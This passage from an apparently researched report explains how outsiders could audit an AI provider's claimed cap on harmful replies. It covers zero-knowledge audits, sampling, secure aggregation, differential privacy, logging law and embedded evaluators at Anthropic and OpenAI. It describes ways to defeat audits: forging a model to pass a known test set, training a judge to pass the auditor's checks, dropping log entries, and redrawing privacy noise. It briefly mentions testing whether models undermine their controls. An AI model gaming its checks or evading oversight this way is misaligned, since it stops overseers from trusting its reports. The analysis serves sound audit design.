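*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) solved a similar problem for fairness. It audits models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Its simplest fairness measure is the gap in approval rates between two groups, which is 8 percentage points if the model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 52% in the other. The provider has to prove that the gap is below a public limit.

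The provider holds the model and a private set of test cases. Each client holds one application. The auditor starts with nothing. The audit has three phases:

1. The provider commits to the model and the test cases, and proves in zero knowledge that the gap on those cases is below the limit.
2. A client sends a signed application, and the provider returns a signed decision. The client then hashes the application, the decision and some random bits that the two generated together, and sends the hash to the auditor. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who lied.
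3. The provider commits to its records of all the decisions and proves that the gap across them is below the limit. The auditor draws the same number of records at random from each group. For each one, the provider proves that the committed model really makes that decision and that the record matches the hash the client sent.

The second-to-last check catches a provider that uses one model for the audit and another for its clients, and the last check catches a provider that rewrites its records. The auditor learns the size of each group but sees no applications.

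Only the sampled records need the expensive proofs. Franzese and colleagues show why this is enough. Changing one decision in a group of *N* people moves that group's approval rate by 1/*N*. To shift the gap by *ε*, the provider must therefore falsify at least a share *ε*/2 of the records in one of the two groups. If the auditor checks *ν* records from each group, the chance of catching the provider is at least

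1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*.

With 7,600 checks, 3,800 per group, a provider that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection. For a quarter-point shift, the chance is 0.9%.

An authenticated answer takes about 0.23 seconds, so clients hardly notice the audit. For very simple models, the final phase took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For an image model with 42.5 million parameters serving a million clients, Franzese and colleagues estimate a total of 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years if every answer came with its own proof. *FairZK* (2025) later reported fairness proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in some cases.

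### From a fairness gap to a harm cap

The main difference is that OATH can count loan decisions directly, because they are the model's own output, while harm labels come from a separate judge. The provider can still use OATH's shortcut by running the judge normally on all 100,000 risky exchanges, committing to the labels, proving their total, and then proving the judge's work on only a random sample.

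To lower the reported flag rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the provider has to hide 100 flags, which means falsifying 100 labels. About 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. At FlashProve's speed, these checks would take about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 256 for checking every label. The halving in OATH's formula does not apply here because there is only one group.

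A harm cap also requires much finer checks. An error of one percentage point may be tolerable when the permitted fairness gap is 15 points, but it is twice the October cap. Even an error of a tenth of a point can change whether a provider passes. To detect ten false labels instead of 100, the auditor would need about 26,000 checks, or 67 GPU-hours. Proving all 100,000 labels would take only about four times as much computation and leave none unchecked.

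OATH's sampling method would help check a separate cap on harm to minors. It draws a fixed number of records from each group without first revealing who is in which group, so the auditor could sample enough minors without being told every user's age.

Some of OATH's assumptions fit a harm cap badly. Franzese and colleagues assume that clients are genuine, describe themselves truthfully and don't collude with the provider. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, somebody who wanted a harmful reply and got it has little reason to send the auditor a hash. Receipts have the same problem. An independent gateway could send the hashes instead. OATH also assumes that someone has already checked clients' identities, which rules out fake clients, but chat services often let people sign up with little more than an email address.

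### When the provider has seen the test

A sound proof can still certify a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* uses the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model judges claims accurately, but the insurer sees the test cases before it commits to a model.

The insurer builds its training data from those test cases, giving each its correct answer and adding almost identical cases labelled "deny". A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, learns from this data to answer the test cases correctly and deny nearly everything else. The insurer then proves, truthfully, that it trained the committed model correctly on the committed data and that the model passes the test.

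In the paper's experiments, a model forged in this way could prove over 99% accuracy on the audit set but score less than 30% on fresh cases from the same source. The attack also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the attack, because the provider can add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike. Of nine published certification schemes, six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six are vulnerable only if they use public test data, as their descriptions suggest they do. OATH is one of the three schemes that resist the attack, because it keeps checking the decisions that real clients receive.

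The remedy is test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The provider has to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases, and the auditor has to stop using those cases once the provider has learned much about them.

A harm cap measured on the October log uses real requests, so the provider can't prepare for them in this way. The judge is easier to manipulate. If the provider supplies the judge and knows which human-labelled conversations the auditor will test it on, the provider could train it to agree with people on those conversations and call almost everything else harmless. The proof that this judge flagged few entries would be valid even if many entries were harmful. The auditor should therefore choose the judge and measure its error rates on entries drawn after both the judge and the log are fixed.

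### Running the judge in protected hardware

Running the judge inside an attested machine slows it by around 20%, according to the estimate cited earlier, while a proof makes it dozens of times slower. The protected program would receive the conversations from the provider and the judge from the auditor, check the entries against the published root, and sign only the total. This also keeps the judge secret from the provider, so the auditor can use the same judge for more than a month.

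In exchange, the auditor has to trust more parties. Song points out that attestation moves trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. For a routine cap on mostly minor harms, a protected machine run by an independent company is probably the best choice today. To check the hardware, the auditor could demand full proofs for a few hundred randomly chosen entries.

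### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation adds up numbers held by many people without revealing any individual's number. In a simple version, each user's device splits its count of harmful replies into two random-looking shares and sends one to the auditor and the other to the provider.

| | True count | Share sent to the auditor | Share sent to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0 | 62 | −62 |
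| User B | 1 | 48 | −47 |
| User C | 0 | −37 | 37 |
| Total | 1 | 73 | −72 |

The auditor and the provider publish their totals, 73 and −72. These sum to 1, so users reported one harmful reply. Neither party can tell which user reported it unless the two pool their shares. Franzese and colleagues describe a similar, earlier fairness audit, in which clients split a sensitive attribute, such as race, between the company and a regulator.

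Adding up the reports takes very little computation, but the total is only as accurate as the reports. A user who wanted a harmful reply can report zero, and a hostile user can report a thousand. A zero-knowledge proof attached to each report can show that the number is 0 or 1, but not that it is correct. Secure aggregation is therefore best for combining counts from parties the auditor already trusts, such as independent gateways in several countries that may not share their users' data.

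### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal information about one person. If a clinic counts 12 harmful replies from its chatbot before adding one patient's records and 13 afterwards, anyone who sees both totals learns that the patient received a harmful reply. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure, so that any given result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

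The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the count and on a privacy parameter, usually written *ε*, with smaller values giving more privacy. If each person can change the count by at most one and *ε* = 1, a standard method shifts the count by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases. That is negligible for a count of 1,435 flagged replies, but far too much for a count of catastrophic replies, where the difference between zero and one matters.

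The noise also has to grow if one person can appear many times. Someone with 50 flagged replies changes the total by 50, so hiding that person takes 50 times as much noise, or about 150 either way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an attack that exploits this in certificates of private training. The provider copies a person's data several times and gets a valid certificate for a model that protects that person much less than certified. A harm count should therefore limit how many entries each user contributes, or count users instead of replies.

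Differential privacy limits what a published number reveals about individuals, but it doesn't stop the provider from misreporting that number. A provider with 600 harmful replies could start from a false count of 450 and add the noise correctly. It could also draw the noise several times and publish the lowest result, unless it has to prove that it drew the noise only once.

### A valid proof over a false log

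The provider in the earlier example left 101 harmful exchanges out of its log so that the log showed 499 harmful replies to 99,899 risky requests. With an error-free judge, the provider can prove in zero knowledge that this log meets the 0.5% cap. The proof is valid and its soundness error is still 2⁻¹⁰³, but the true rate of harmful replies is 0.6%.

Keeping conversations private makes false logs harder to notice. An auditor who reads the conversations may spot replies that don't fit the questions or a run of near-identical exchanges, although the experiment with altered records showed that readers are unreliable at this. An auditor who receives only a proof can't see any such signs.

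The statement therefore needs a fourth condition that ties the log to a record the provider doesn't control. Every fingerprint from the independent gateway must belong to exactly one log entry, and every entry must have a fingerprint. If the log stores the same fingerprints, the auditor can compare the two lists without seeing any text. Without this condition, a valid proof shows only that the provider has 99,899 texts of which the judge flags at most 499, and the provider could have written all of them itself.

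## What providers record and open to outsiders in 2026

To certify the October claim, an auditor needs a declared cap, a log whose roots outsiders hold, an independent gateway, and judges the provider didn't choose. No law or agreement described below provides all four. Companies publish some rates from real traffic, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

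Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and worries that talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which is much harder to measure than harmful chat replies. A harm cap would be precise enough to audit, but a provider has to declare one first.

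### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under a 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts. An ordinary chat service isn't on either list, so the article probably wouldn't cover the October service.

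For most high-risk systems, the article states what the logs are for but does not list what they must contain. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 12*, requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it. A log could serve all these purposes without containing the full text of every reply.

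The third paragraph of Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition cameras. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not record inputs that produced no match. An auditor could use a log with only these fields to estimate how often the system matched the wrong person, but not how often it missed someone in the database.

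According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, the developer must keep the logs under its control, and an organisation that uses the system must keep them for at least six months. National authorities can demand logs from the developer, but they can't tell from the developer's own record alone whether it is complete.

Article 12 sets no permitted rate of harm and doesn't require hash chains, published roots or an independent party to write the logs. Zhao and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A developer could therefore comply with the article and still be unable to prove that its system stayed within a cap.

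*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that current logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough to satisfy the article when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Such details are needed to check a promise that a person reviews every risky reply, but not to check a cap on harmful replies.

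### What the draft standards add

Standards bodies are writing more detailed guidance, and Zhao and colleagues compared the drafts current in September 2026. One draft, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), covers how AI agents get permission to act. It requires tamper-evident audit records, which would support integrity, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

The IETF draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the entry "send email" and still not know whether the email went to a client or a journalist. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, recommends logging those details. The IETF draft also leaves each organisation to set its own policy and criteria for compliance.

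A NIST draft on documentation covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. This is a serious gap for a harm cap because the October rate depends on the two model versions and also on the router, the hidden instructions and the safety filters. A provider could change any of those last three while the documentation of both models stayed accurate.

### Rules and pledges in the United States

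California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

Another California law from 2025, SB 243, comes closer to requiring a harm count. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Operators count the referrals themselves and don't have to report a total, such as the number of users or conversations, to compare them with. An operator would report zero referrals if its chatbot missed every sign of suicidal intent or if its users were never in danger.

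In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In practice, a company can still turn an evaluator down. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

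### Rates that AI companies publish

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025, described earlier, are among the most detailed figures that any AI company has published from real conversations. But they count people in distress, and a provider isn't to blame for all of that distress. For its own replies, OpenAI reported only a relative change, estimating that an update had cut unsuitable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. A cut of that size could take the rate from 1% to 0.35%, below the October cap, or from 10% to 3.5%, seven times the cap.

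OpenAI defined the categories, ran the detection and did the counting. Clinicians it had recruited rated some of the replies, which supports how the replies were judged, but nobody outside the company could draw a fresh sample from the traffic. The figures are also small enough that the detector's errors could greatly distort them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly.

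Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions has the same limitation, since the company chose what to monitor and what to count. Such figures are still useful because they give the public some idea of the scale of a problem and commit the company to a definition it can't quietly abandon. They would be far more useful if the company also published a root for the month they cover, so that an auditor could check them afterwards.

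### What happened when social media companies reported on themselves

Meta's prevalence figures are the closest precedent for a harm rate. Meta samples views of content on its platforms, has reviewers label the content, and publishes the share of views that were of rule-breaking content. Its first figure for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. This kind of figure suits a cap because it has a stated unit and a denominator, and it includes harmful content that the company failed to remove.

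Meta then hired the accounting firm EY to assess its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects. An AI provider could already commission the same kind of report to support its definition and calculation. In Meta's case, however, the company set the criteria and chose and paid the assessor, and outsiders had no separate record of what people had seen.

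The data a company gives outsiders can badly mislead them. Facebook gave academic researchers a large dataset on how people interacted with posts and links, and told them it covered all US users. In September 2021, the New York Times reported that the data left out about half of those users. The missing users were those who hadn't engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, so the omission depended on the behaviour that many of the researchers were studying.

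Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with Facebook's public report on popular posts. Facebook blamed a technical error. The comparison revealed the problem because two of the company's own records disagreed, and an adversarial provider would take care to keep its records consistent.

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms to send a public database a record of each decision to remove or restrict content. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X.

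Public access made that comparison possible, which is an advantage over a log that only one auditor sees. But platforms write their own entries, and the database holds only decisions to act. Harmful posts that a platform left up have no entry, so nobody can calculate a harm rate from the database. Similarly, if an AI provider published every reply it had blocked, the record would still omit the harmful replies it let through.

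### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to work mainly on models nearly ready for release. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late to catch risks from models a company already uses internally. They also miss weaknesses in procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every deployment. For a harm cap, that gap in monitoring would be a failure of completeness.

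On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had a team at the company with much the same access as Anthropic staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

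METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic also decides what belongs in those categories, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If METR ever audited a harm limit, it could presumably publish the rate of harm but not the conversations behind it, which is reasonable because people tell chatbots private things.

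METR staff had been at Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not harm to customers.

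The main weakness of the arrangement is the company's power to redact evidence. In the opening note of the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

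A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions, and Anthropic declined to hand over the missing material. In the company's letter of reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR, much as METR would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. This is better than relying on Anthropic's word, because METR has less reason to flatter the company, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

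METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what non-public material can add. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to establish this. Treating every unlabelled reply as harmless would be the equivalent mistake in a harm count.

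METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

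Anthropic has a different arrangement, in which it pays the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators. Until pooled or government funding exists, an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has the same conflict of interest as EY had at Meta.

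### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI had already let METR stress-test the monitoring of its internal AI agents. The new agreements are broader than that, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

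Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by reward. It can sample versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An audit of a harm cap would need customers' conversations instead.

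Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for outside access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

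OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Assessors' conversations with staff are the most contested part of their access. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,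 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

### An inspector inside and an auditor with logs

An inspector can find out how a log is produced. Suppose the October service has a bug that drops the entry whenever a user stops a reply halfway. The bug leaves no trace in the log, but an engineer may mention it, or the inspector may find it in the logging code. An inspector with enough access could also learn that the router reads requests before choosing a version, or that the provider's internal estimate of harm is well above the one it published. An auditor who has only the log could miss all of this, however large the sample.

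However, fifteen interviews can't establish that no more than one exchange in a thousand is missing. An inspector's judgement has no stated error probability, and two good inspectors may disagree. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent. A careful, deceptive provider can also keep an inspector away from the people who know the truth.

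The two approaches would work best together. An inspector could confirm that every route to users passes through the independent gateway, that the gateway fingerprints replies before the provider can alter them, and that the running software matches the published commitments. The auditor could then calculate the harm rate from the log and the gateway's record. This would require much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic, and the inspector would report little that a company could call a trade secret.

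The table sets out which of the six premises each arrangement supports at present.

| Arrangement | Premises it supports | What an audit of a harm cap would still need |
|---|---|---|
| EU logs under Article 12, from December 2027 | None by itself, although a log has to exist | A cap, protection against changes, a second writer |
| IETF draft for AI agents | Integrity | Details of each action, a policy, a second writer |
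| California's count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Part of the definition | A denominator, and the cases the chatbot missed |
| OpenAI's estimates from real traffic | Part of the definition and of the judging | A committed log that outsiders can sample |
| Meta's prevalence figures with EY's assessment | Definition and calculation, on Meta's criteria | An independent record of what people saw |
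| EU database of moderation decisions | Part of the definition, through a common format | Harmful posts that the platforms left up |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Potentially all six, by inspection | A declared cap, customer traffic in scope, evidence that others can check |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Parts of provenance and judging, for training and internal use | A declared cap, customers' conversations, a second writer |
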